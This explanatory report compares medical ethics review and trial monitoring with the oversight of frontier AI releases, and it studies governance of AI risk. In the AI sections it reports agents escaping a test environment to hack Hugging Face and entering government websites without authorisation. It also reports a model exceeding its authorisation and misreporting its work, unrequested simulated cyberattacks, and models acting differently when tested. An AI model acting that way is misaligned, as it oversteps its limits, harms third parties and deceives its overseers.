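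Between March 2004 and September 2005, more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan adopted the checklist and other safety measures with federal funding. Bloodstream infections from central lines fell by 66%. After Pronovost and his colleagues published the result in 2006, a reader complained to federal officials that no ethics board had reviewed the study, according to *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded* (2008).

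The complaint went to OHRP, the federal office that enforces the Common Rule, which reported its findings in a letter of 19 July 2007. The ethics board at Johns Hopkins had seen an application but had declared the study exempt under a rule for research on existing records. The application reached the board in September 2003, six months before the first hospital began, so the records did not exist yet. OHRP concluded that this was research on people without proper review or consent, and that the subjects included the patients and the staff who cared for them.

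Sources disagree about who stopped the project. O'Reilly (2008), a reporter for American Medical News, wrote that OHRP had ordered the hospitals to stop collecting data. But OHRP's letter of 6 November 2007 records that Johns Hopkins itself had told Pronovost to suspend the project until its board approved it. Even without an order, Johns Hopkins had strong reason to do so, because OHRP had suspended nearly all the university's federally funded research on people six years earlier.

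On 30 December the surgeon Atul Gawande wrote in the *New York Times* that OHRP had stopped a programme that saved lives, and that Johns Hopkins had also had to halt plans to extend it to New Jersey and Rhode Island. Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan* reports OHRP's reply that it had never prohibited the checklist, and that any hospital could adopt it to improve care without asking an ethics board. Only the collection and analysis of follow-up data had stopped.

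The Johns Hopkins board approved the project on 4 January 2008. Six weeks later OHRP (2008) closed the case and wrote that the project no longer needed approval, because the hospitals were now using the checklist as ordinary care and sending Johns Hopkins only anonymous data. It added that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. OHRP's acting director said in the announcement that the regulations "should not have inhibited this activity".

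If the Johns Hopkins board had classified the study correctly in 2003, one experienced member could probably have approved it without a meeting. Instead, the board wrongly exempted it. Other boards following the case would have learned that granting an exemption too freely could bring a federal investigation, while needlessly reviewing a checklist would bring only some complaints from doctors. This imbalance in blame makes boards stricter even when the regulations allow flexibility.

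The case also exposed an odd feature of the rules, which let a hospital introduce a new routine for every patient without any review because that is care. If the hospital sets out to learn whether the routine works and to tell others, that is research, and the Common Rule may apply. Pronovost thought this would leave efforts to improve hospitals without data. OHRP answered that hospitals could track their own results freely, but it had also told Johns Hopkins that the definition of the boundary in the hospital's written policy was "not always true".

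The lost data mattered because the Michigan result was less certain than its admirers believed. The study had no control group, so it could not show that the programme caused the fall in infections. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, a study of an English attempt to copy the programme, reviews the later evidence. In a randomised trial elsewhere, infections fell by more in hospitals that used the programme than the general downward trend would explain. A smaller share of patients died in hospital in 95 Michigan hospitals than in 364 others nearby, but deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly faster. The programme therefore probably reduced infections, but its effect on deaths is less clear. When England introduced its version, infections fell sharply, but they also fell in units that had not started yet.

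Whitney also cites SUPPORT, an American trial that compared two levels of oxygen, both in common use, for very premature babies. In a 2012 article in *Pediatrics*, Whitney argued that during the years the trial was delayed, doctors knew less about how to prevent blindness and death in these babies. The trial found that about 20% of babies on the lower level died, compared with 16% on the higher one. In 2013 OHRP criticised the investigators because many consent forms had not mentioned that the choice of level might affect survival. Many doctors were furious, since babies in both groups had done better than babies outside the trial. But parents had some right to know that the trial was testing, among other things, whether the oxygen level affected how many babies died.

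### How long review takes, and what else takes time

Undark (2024) described Jake Seliger, who had terminal cancer, hoped to enter one of two trials, and was frustrated that bureaucracy could delay them. Patients in his position can't see which part of the process is slow, and only a few published figures separate the parts.

According to Hunter, applications to ethics committees in New South Wales, Australia, spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012. The committees had them for 45 of those days, and the researchers had them for the other 32, presumably to answer questions and make changes. The committees are still responsible for some of those 32 days, because researchers have to answer unnecessary questions too. Review times varied widely, from 33 to 165 days.

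Recent British figures are better. MHRA's *Launch of clinical trial reforms* (2026), a press release from the British drug regulator, reports that the regulator's scientific review and the ethics review, which now run together, take 41 days on average, less than half as long as a few years ago. Setting up a trial that goes through this process takes 122 days, down from 169. If the 41 days fall within the 122, as they appear to, two-thirds of the time goes on other steps, such as agreeing contracts with hospitals, training staff and finding the first patient.

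For the United States, recent sources give only a combined figure for the delay from ethics review and other steps. In June 2026 the US health department announced Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to speed up early trials and win back research from China. *HHS Launches Operation TrialBlazer To Advance US Clinical Research Leadership* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that ethics review, contract negotiations and other requirements can together add 13 months between the end of the FDA's 30-day check and the first patient's enrolment. In China, sponsors must start within 12 weeks. The article singles out budget and contract negotiations among the causes of delay after FDA clearance, and also mentions recruitment, doctors' lack of involvement and narrow entry criteria.

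Harpreet Singh, a former head of an FDA cancer division who now works for a company that runs trials, told BioSpace in *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA's Trialblazer rolls out* that the major delays in early trials occur at hospitals, not at the FDA. Hospital delays include ethics review, so the boards may be responsible for some of them. But even if a board answered overnight, lawyers for the hospital and the company would still have to negotiate details such as who pays for an extra scan.

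The steps can also overlap, which makes it hard to say how much time review adds. If a contract takes five months and review takes two, and both start on the same day, abolishing review would save no time. Review delays a trial only when another step has to wait for it. Whitney and Schneider argue that this happens more than it used to, because boards now want a complete protocol, including the wording of the newspaper advertisements, before they will look at it.

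How much money and effort ethics review takes is even less certain. Whitney and Schneider cite scattered data suggesting that complying with ethics rules can take up to 15% of a research budget. Lee Green's team, which sought approval to observe how 43 veterans' clinics treated high blood pressure, spent about 4,680 staff hours on ethics review over 19 months. That was an extreme case, since every site reviewed the same harmless study.

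Review requirements can lead researchers to abandon studies. A doctor who wrote to Astral Codex Ten described a study that needed a little skin from patients who were already having an operation. The consent form for the operation was one page long, but the form for the study was six, and the board required the doctor to read all of it aloud. The first three patients interrupted to say that they would happily sign but did not want to hear the rest. The doctor gave up after one day and never ran a study of that kind again. Nobody can check the story. But nobody counts abandoned studies either, and figures on review times don't include them.

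### What defenders say

Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards* reports that Schneider emphasizes regulators' admission that they have "no direct evidence" that boards prevent harm. Defenders reply that a prevented harm leaves no record. If a board persuades a company to test patients' kidneys every month and nobody's kidneys fail, no one can tell whether any would have failed without the tests. Heterodox Academy, an association of academics that is quite critical of boards, still thinks they have surely prevented some bad consent and unnecessary harm.

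The reply is fair, but it has the same form as the critics' argument about invisible victims. Neither the people whom boards save nor those whom delay kills appear in the records, so it would be strange to count one group and dismiss the other. Hunter describes the nearest thing to evidence of prevention, a study of the letters in which committees told researchers what to change. Most of the harms the committees identified were relatively minor, and preventing them was a benefit only if the committees were right. He also mentions an international study in which the New Zealand committee was much stricter than the others. The researchers called it overzealous, but it might have been the only one to notice the risks.

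Other defenders care less about the arithmetic. First Things' *Human Subjects Research Ethics Protections Should Not be Dilluted* objected to Whitney and Schneider's method because, since Nuremberg, protecting the people in a study has mattered more than finishing it quickly. That is a good reason not to force risks on anyone for the sake of future patients, but a poor reason to spend four months reviewing a questionnaire or to read six pages aloud to someone who has already agreed.

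A better argument for caution is that research scandals damage public trust. The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman, who interviewed dozens of ethics board chairs, administrators and members for his book *The Ethics Police?* (2015), told IRB Advisor that he takes a cholesterol drug and is grateful to the scientists behind it, but that people remember being railroaded into experiments, as at Tuskegee. The economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated in 2018 that when the Tuskegee study became public, older Black men grew more distrustful of doctors and saw them less, which cut their life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half. If that is even roughly right, a research scandal can cause far more deaths than a slow trial.

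This shows that abuse destroys trust, but it doesn't show that the current amount of review preserves it. If a board asked hard questions about dangerous trials and approved harmless studies quickly, patients would probably trust it at least as much as a board that treats both alike.

### Have the reforms worked?

American regulators revised the Common Rule in 2017, and most of the changes took effect in 2018 and 2019. LeCompte and Young (2020) explain in *Revised Common Rule Changes to the Consent Process and Consent Form* that the revision was meant to cut paperwork for low-risk research and strengthen protection in riskier trials. The new rule excludes oral history, journalism and biography from its definition of research, which settled much of Schrag's complaint on behalf of historians. It also exempts more surveys, interviews and harmless behavioural experiments, and drops yearly review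 for many low-risk studies. Consent forms must now open with a short summary of the key information.

It is unclear how much time this saved, because regulators set up no good way to measure it before and after. The drafters had proposed an online tool that would let researchers find out for themselves whether a study was exempt, but they left it out of the final rule, which probably limited the savings. Most universities still require someone in the board's office to confirm an exemption, so a sociologist with a harmless questionnaire has to fill in a form and wait. City Journal calls the reforms token, and complains that boards still weigh risk more heavily than benefit and that researchers still have no appeal. That criticism is too harsh on the exclusion for historians but fair about drug trials, for which the revision changed little apart from the number of boards.

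Since January 2018 the National Institutes of Health has required most American multi-site studies that it funds to use a single ethics board, and the Common Rule added a similar requirement two years later. The best evidence that this saves time comes from a 2010 study in which Todd Wagner and his colleagues compared hospitals that used the National Cancer Institute's central board with hospitals that used their own. Review by the central board was about 34 days faster and saved each hospital roughly $700 a study. But too few hospitals were using the central board at the time for those savings to cover the cost of running it.

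Those hospitals had chosen to use the central board, and reluctant ones may gain less. Each hospital has to sign an agreement to rely on the outside board, and often keeps its own checks on staff training, radiation and conflicts of interest. A single board prevents the worst waste, in which dozens of committees rewrite the same form, but it can also become another office the hospital has to deal with.

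Trials like the heart pill's, which a company pays for and the FDA regulates, have no such requirement. The FDA proposed one in September 2022 in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research*. In its impact analysis, the agency expected lower costs and earlier starts, which could bring new products to market sooner. Hurley pointed out in *FDA Proposes New Rule on Cooperative Research to Harmonize with Common Rule* that the proposed exceptions differ from those in the Common Rule, so a hospital running both kinds of study would have to follow two lists of exceptions.

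As of February 2026, the proposal had not changed the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cooperative research*, which still said that institutions "may use joint review", its wording since 1981. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that Operation TrialBlazer's plan still lists duplicative ethics review among the causes of slow research. Many companies already use one commercial board for most of their sites, so requiring a single board would mainly affect hospitals that insist on their own.

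The FDA has moved slightly faster on consent. According to Ropes & Gray's *Inching Toward Harmonization* (2024), a 2016 law required the agency to align its rules with the Common Rule. In 2018 it proposed letting boards waive or alter consent in studies with no more than minimal risk, and it finished the rule about five years later. The rule would cover a study like the Michigan checklist if the FDA regulated it. It would not have shortened the consent form in ISIS-2, because a drug that dissolves clots can cause bleeding in the brain, which is more than a minimal risk.

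Britain has gone further with new regulations that came into force on 28 April 2026. The Health Research Authority's *Transforming the UK's clinical trial landscape* sets out the changes. Combined review, in which a researcher makes one application for both scientific and ethical approval, is now law. Sponsors of low-intervention trials, which test authorised medicines in routine care, may use simpler ways of seeking and recording consent. This comes close to what Collins wanted for heart attack patients, although a committee must still judge whether the simpler method is fair to them.

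The rules also give regulators and ethics committees at most 30 days to decide, and 14 for early trials in healthy volunteers, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK clinical trials*. About a fifth of trials need only a notification to the drug regulator, not its full approval, though an ethics committee still reviews them. Some changes to ongoing trials take effect automatically unless the regulators raise a concern within 14 days. In a pilot that ended in March 2026, such changes took an average of seven days.

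Automatic approval corrects the incentive that Schneider describes, since officials who want to delay a change have to act and give a reason. But a busy office could let a harmful change through without reading it. British regulators limit this risk by restricting the automatic route to changes that raise no new safety concerns, though the sponsor makes the initial claim that a change qualifies, and officials have two weeks to notice if that claim is wrong.

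The 41-day average for review and the fall in set-up time to 122 days both predate the new regulations, so they reflect combined review under the old regulations, along with whatever else sped trials up. Both figures come from a press release in which the agencies that ran the reforms announced more of them. The regulators publish average times, but to find out whether faster review makes trials less safe, they would also need to publish how often patients come to serious harm in trials that had faster review, compared with similar trials that did not.

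## Who can stop the release of a frontier AI model today?

No American or British law requires an AI company to get anyone's approval before it releases a new model. As of December 2026, the people who can reliably stop a release work for the company or sit on its board. Outsiders can test a model and publish the results, and the European Commission can make a company withdraw one, but the release goes ahead if none of them acts.

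Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A company pretrains a model on a vast amount of text, then trains it further, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. Staff may use the model long before customers do. Companies usually release a model by giving customers access over the internet, which the company can switch off. Some companies instead publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and nobody can take those back once people have downloaded them.

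A model can also do harm before its release. In July 2026, AI agents (models that act on computers by themselves) escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment at OpenAI and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A veto over releases would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was only testing the agents.

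### OpenAI's committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards for each new level of capability. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions. The advisory group has about as much formal power as a monitoring board but is less independent, since its members work for the people they advise.

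In 2024, OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a release until the committee's safety concerns were met. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee was to become an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee at that point, but the remaining members were all OpenAI directors.

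In October 2025 this arrangement became part of an agreement with two states. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, was to keep control of the new company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the original plan, thinks the most important one is that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. The foundation can also halt the release of a model, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

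This is the closest any of these companies comes to an ethics review board's veto, because executives can't lawfully release a model that the foundation has halted. The committee's independence is weaker. Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who don't sit on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The others may sit on both. The foundation also owned about a quarter of the company after the restructuring, so a delay that lowers the company's value also costs the foundation money.

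It is unclear whether a release needs the committee's approval or only the absence of an objection. The campaigners refer to "approval rights" over safety decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers, and adds that the advisory group "may" review the conclusions and the committee may oversee them. Under that wording, a release could go ahead even if the committee never met, whereas a trial can't start until its ethics board has approved it. The public also doesn't know how the committee has used its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

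### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar". According to a fuller version of her statement, quoted in The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it told users about the work it had done. Tom Duff Gordon, a policy executive, later told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

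The refusal came at an awkward time for OpenAI, the day before its annual developer conference. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and the heads of the AI companies were due at the White House the day after the refusal. A company under less scrutiny might have released the model. OpenAI's safety and policy staff explained the decision, but it is not public whether the Safety and Security Committee took part in it.

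The equivalent in a clinical trial would be a sponsor dropping its own drug, which it can do without any board. The harder case would be if the researchers had raised the same concerns and the leadership had released the model anyway. Outsiders might never have heard about the objection.

### Anthropic and the others

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" have judged whether a model is safe enough to release, and then informed the board. Anthropic also created a trust, whose members own no shares in the company, that can elect a majority of its directors. The trust can therefore change who runs the company, but it doesn't vote on whether to release a model.

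Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, included a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may give the lead to a careless one. But the change removes the promise when the race is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to release a model too soon.

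Nine months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the pretraining of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Amodei would extend it if he was unhappy with progress by January. The pause came at a difficult time for Anthropic, which had joined the stock market only eleven days earlier.

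A voluntary pause can last as long as a promised one, and this one may do a lot of good. But in February Anthropic gave up a commitment that outsiders could hold it to. When an executive decides case by case, outsiders have nothing like a trial's stopping boundary to compare his decision with.

Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also leave the decision to their own people. Under the safety frameworks they published in early 2025, Google DeepMind sends its plans for handling a dangerous model to internal safety councils, while Meta relies on senior managers and Microsoft on executive officers or their delegates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies, including these three, OpenAI and Anthropic. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which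 a company promises stronger safeguards. Each company writes its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them.

### Testers from outside

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, an American nonprofit, test models that companies share with them before release. Neither can require access to a model or block its release.

In 2026 the institute found that one of OpenAI's Astra models launched unrequested simulated cyberattacks more often than its predecessors, according to The Citizen. The newspaper names GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back, but the finding may concern the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. Either way, no rule required OpenAI to act on the result.

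Testing a finished model also comes late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that studies whether models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why such tests are not enough. A model may do its worst damage before release, inside the company that built it; the danger may depend as much on that company's monitoring and procedures as on the model; and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the deeper work itself, but the Hugging Face attack supports its point about timing.

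METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Like a monitoring board, METR examined activity already under way, but it couldn't make any of the companies stop.

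### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access at Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The companies have since kept these promises to quite different degrees.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more generous. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has given up the right to block their reports. It can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's design, and METR can say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. Lower-tier evaluators, such as the biosecurity nonprofit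 SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Their access varies:

- Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and to test the company's monitoring.
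- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems.

Critics quickly pointed out how much OpenAI still controls. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which staff they may speak to. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of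 work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell the public that it refused. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised. That seems fair, since an employee who could talk freely only to approved colleagues would not have ordinary employee access.

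Embedded evaluators can publish their concerns, which monitoring boards usually can't do. But under the published terms, no evaluator is asked to recommend for or against a release, whereas a monitoring board recommends after each meeting whether a trial should continue. An evaluator who becomes worried partway through her work has to decide for herself whether to warn the executives or wait for the final report, and the model may reach customers before she finishes writing it.

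Financial ties also complicate their independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, pays it directly for the work, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. The FDA gives similar advice about members of monitoring boards. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

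### The White House

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers. The company puts internal controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor also checks them, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audits and enforces any fixes. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for the board committees to first meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

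The auditor examines the company's controls, much as a financial auditor examines its accounts, and has no say over whether a model is released. A board committee could delay a release until the company fixed a fault, but its members would be the company's own directors. The AI Responsibility Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding". It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

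The administration has come closer to a veto simply by making requests. In June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). OpenAI restricted the release. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who could use the latest models, but a White House official denied that it approved releases (reprinted in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

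The government's scheme for examining models before release is voluntary, so a company could in principle have refused. But refusing would risk angering a government that regulates the company and may also buy its products. A sponsor that receives bad news from its monitoring board faces similar pressure, but that board works under a charter. The government's scheme has no agreed standard of evidence that companies and the public can consult, and no clear way for a company to appeal if it thinks the officials are wrong.

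### What the law allows

The European Union has the strongest legal power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the company to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

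The European Commission can issue a binding order to withdraw a model from the European market, but companies don't need its permission before a release. This power resembles the FDA's power to halt a running trial, but the Commission has no equivalent of the 30 days in which the FDA can object before a trial starts. Customers can use the model while the Commission investigates. The order would also apply only in Europe, so the company could keep selling the model elsewhere.

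California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish information about each new frontier model when they release it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It allows fines but doesn't let officials block a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under this law and its public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

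Two other California bills from 2025 deal with outside checks on AI. As introduced, SB 813 would let state-approved private organisations certify developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm. A developer refused certification could still release its model, but without that legal protection. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct.

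A court could also intervene, but only after a lawsuit. On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that he wants a judge to order the company to test and develop its models safely. Such an order would bind OpenAI and might delay a model, but it would come after the attack. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

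The suit also casts doubt on the 2025 agreement, in which Bonta accepted the OpenAI Foundation's control of the company as a safeguard. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), he is now suing both the foundation and the company, and accuses them of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. His allegations are unproven, but if an attorney general with subpoenas struggles to get information, an assessor who depends on OpenAI's goodwill may do no better.

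Amodei wants Congress to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced systems, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Congress is also debating a bill that would require independent security audits. The following answers cover the bodies that exist now, before any such law has passed.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Can it block a release? | What happens if it says nothing |
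|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board, from its own directors | Information from the company | Yes | The release apparently goes ahead |
| Executives and internal councils at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft | The company | Whatever the company knows | Yes, if the executives agree | The model stays inside until an executive approves it |
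| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Models that companies agree to share | No | The release goes ahead |
| METR, inside Anthropic | Anthropic invites it; METR employs the staff | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | No, but it can publish | The release goes ahead |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI chooses them | Selected models, records and staff | No, but they can publish within limits | The release goes ahead |
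| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | The company's safety controls | No | The release goes ahead |
| US administration | The president | Models that companies submit voluntarily | Not formally, but companies have restricted releases at its request | The release goes ahead |
| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | Documents and models, on demand | It can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | The model stays on sale |
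| California's attorney general | The state's voters | Published reports, and evidence under subpoena | Only if a court orders it | The release goes ahead |

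## What would a monitoring board for frontier AI releases look like?

A monitoring board for AI would be a small group of outside experts who see test results and reports of harm as a company releases a model in stages, and advise or decide whether the next stage should begin. No AI company appears to have one. Researchers have proposed bodies that would do some of this work, and several technology companies have set up ethics boards, two of which collapsed.

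### Borrowing from medicine

People who look to medicine for ways to govern AI usually choose the ethics review board as their model. Jordan's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) draws on ethics review boards and on the committees that review animal experiments and work with dangerous microbes. Peaceful Science, a group that writes about science and religion, wants the government to require companies to get a local ethics board's approval before deploying a new AI product. IEEE Innovation at Work's *How Institutional Review Boards Can Reduce AI Risks* advises companies to set up their own boards, with at least one outside member, and to decide how much authority those boards have, which would allow a company to give its board none.

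*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest comparison between ethics boards and AI oversight, and proposes committees with the power to block military and surveillance uses of AI research. It matches features of ethics boards to AI equivalents, so that review before a study starts becomes review before a university licenses a model. In one example, a research funder requires each institution to have a committee of at least two academics, one ethicist or policy expert, and two people from communities that the research might harm. The committee could block uses of research but not the research itself. The proposal is aimed at universities and the military, though, not at companies about to release a chatbot.

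Proposals for AI oversight modeled on data safety monitoring boards seem to be very rare. *Certified Safe* (2024), which bases its approval scheme partly on the FDA's trial phases, comes close in one respect. A company would forecast a model's abilities before training it, and inspectors would compare its progress with the forecast. If the model already matched the best existing ones a third of the way through training and looked likely to improve much further, a board could force a pause. This is much like an interim analysis, except that it measures the model's abilities rather than harm to people.

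Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, instead base their proposal on the monitoring of drugs after approval. Outside evaluators would keep monitoring an AI model while it is in use, and would look at children, teenagers and older people separately because an average can hide a problem in one group. For example, longer sessions might be harmless among adults but a sign of dependence among teenagers.

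Unfortunately, so few people borrow from the monitoring board when they think about AI releases. An ethics board mostly judges a plan. An AI company can describe its tests and safeguards in advance, but nobody knows how a model will behave with millions of customers until some of them have it. Someone then has to look at the results and decide whether to go on, as a monitoring board does during a trial.

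### Advice or a veto

The proposals differ most on whether outside reviewers could block a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors check AI companies' safety claims, with access to unpublished information, but its eight design principles do not include the power to block a release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed an outside evaluator that could not block a release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse releases that failed the tests.

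Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, also wants a veto. He would require vetting before release and block any model that failed. One of his reasons is that the government already stops models, but arbitrarily. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control order that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials. It later lifted the restrictions without explanation. An OpenAI model with similar abilities faced no such order.

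Sexton suggests that either the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, or licensed private auditors could do the vetting. CAISI could easily use classified information, but a White House might use CAISI's decisions to punish a company it disliked. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, a private auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

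That arrangement resembles a monitoring board that advises the regulator as well as the sponsor, which would make a warning much harder to hide. But Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before a release, whether to block it. If the auditor found nothing, or hadn't finished looking, the release would go ahead.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, proposes a board with the final say, but only over a company's internal use of its models. A team of employees would test a new model and write a technical report. An "Internal Deployment Overseeing Board" would then decide whether staff could use the model, who could use it and for what. This decision would come before any review of a release.

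The company would give the board its power and could take it back. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this and cite OpenAI, whose directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of those directors left.

A contract would make the board's power harder to withdraw. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, suggest making the board a separate legal entity and having the company agree to follow its decisions, though they expect few companies to do so. Even with such a contract, the board could not force the company to comply, and the company would at worst owe a contractual penalty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would establish its board by act of Congress, which is a stronger foundation, but it concerns a single national project to build very advanced AI, not competing companies.

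Sahoo and colleagues think only binding authority works, and write that recommendations "consistently fail to constrain motivated actors". This seems too strong, since drug trial sponsors usually take their monitoring boards' advice. But a drug company that ignores its board has to worry about the FDA, ethics boards and injured patients' lawyers. An AI company in the United States has less to fear, so the same advice would probably have less influence.

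### Who appoints the members, and what they see

Stix and colleagues suggest that the company could appoint independent experts to the board or, for models that raise national security concerns, that members could come from government agencies. Schuett and colleagues prefer a committee with time and expertise to choose the first members, who would then choose their successors. Removing a member would take a special majority and a serious reason other than how that member had voted.

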